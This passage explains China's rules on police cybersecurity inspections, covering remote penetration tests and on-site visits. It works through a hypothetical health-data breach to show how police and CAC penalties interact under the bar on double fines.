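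According to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026), the police can check a company's systems remotely or visit its premises. The inspections cover areas such as security management, user logs, known software flaws, recommendation algorithms and the protection of personal information.

| | Remote penetration test | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Police look for flaws and try to break into the system | Officers examine the company's systems and records |
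| Who can do it | Prefecture-level police or higher | County-level police or higher, where the operator is based |
| Notice | Three days | At least two officers present credentials and a written notice |
| Main limit | No disruption to normal business, and no tests on critical infrastructure | One routine visit a year for critical infrastructure and for networks at security level 3 or above |

China ranks networks in five levels by the harm an attack could cause, and a large processor's main systems would normally be at level 3 or above. The yearly cap would therefore protect most large processors from repeated routine visits. But inspectors give priority to companies that have had a security incident or have failed to correct faults after a penalty.

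Three days' notice lets a company fix obvious flaws before a penetration test. That is good for its customers, but the police learn less about how the company normally protects customer data.

The police must share the results of remote tests with the CAC's office at the same level and with the industry regulator. The police can't charge the company for the inspection. They can hire outside technicians, who must pass a background check and keep what they learn confidential. The company's representative generally signs the inspection record, which notes any objections.

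A large processor could face both the police and the CAC after one incident. Suppose hackers steal the heart-rate records of 150,000 Morning Mile users on 11 October 2027. The protection officer must report the theft to the CAC, the telecommunications regulator and the police. The police inspect the servers and find an old, unfixed flaw. Because the records are sensitive and concern more than 100,000 people, the CAC orders an outside audit, which finds that Morning Mile never obtained separate consent to collect them.

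The Administrative Penalty Law forbids authorities from fining a company twice for the same act. If the police have fined Morning Mile for the unfixed flaw, the CAC can't fine the company again for that, but can still fine it for the missing consent. If one act breaks several laws, the authority must apply the one with the highest fine.

The result could still depend on which authority acts first. When two authorities have jurisdiction, the one that opens a case first normally handles it. A county police office could open a case on the flaw within days, but only an authority at provincial level or above can impose the PIPL's largest fines. If the county police treated the leak as a minor security fault and fined Morning Mile 500,000 yuan, the company could argue that the CAC was too late to punish the same fault more severely. To prevent this, the two authorities would have to compare their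 findings before either issued a fine.
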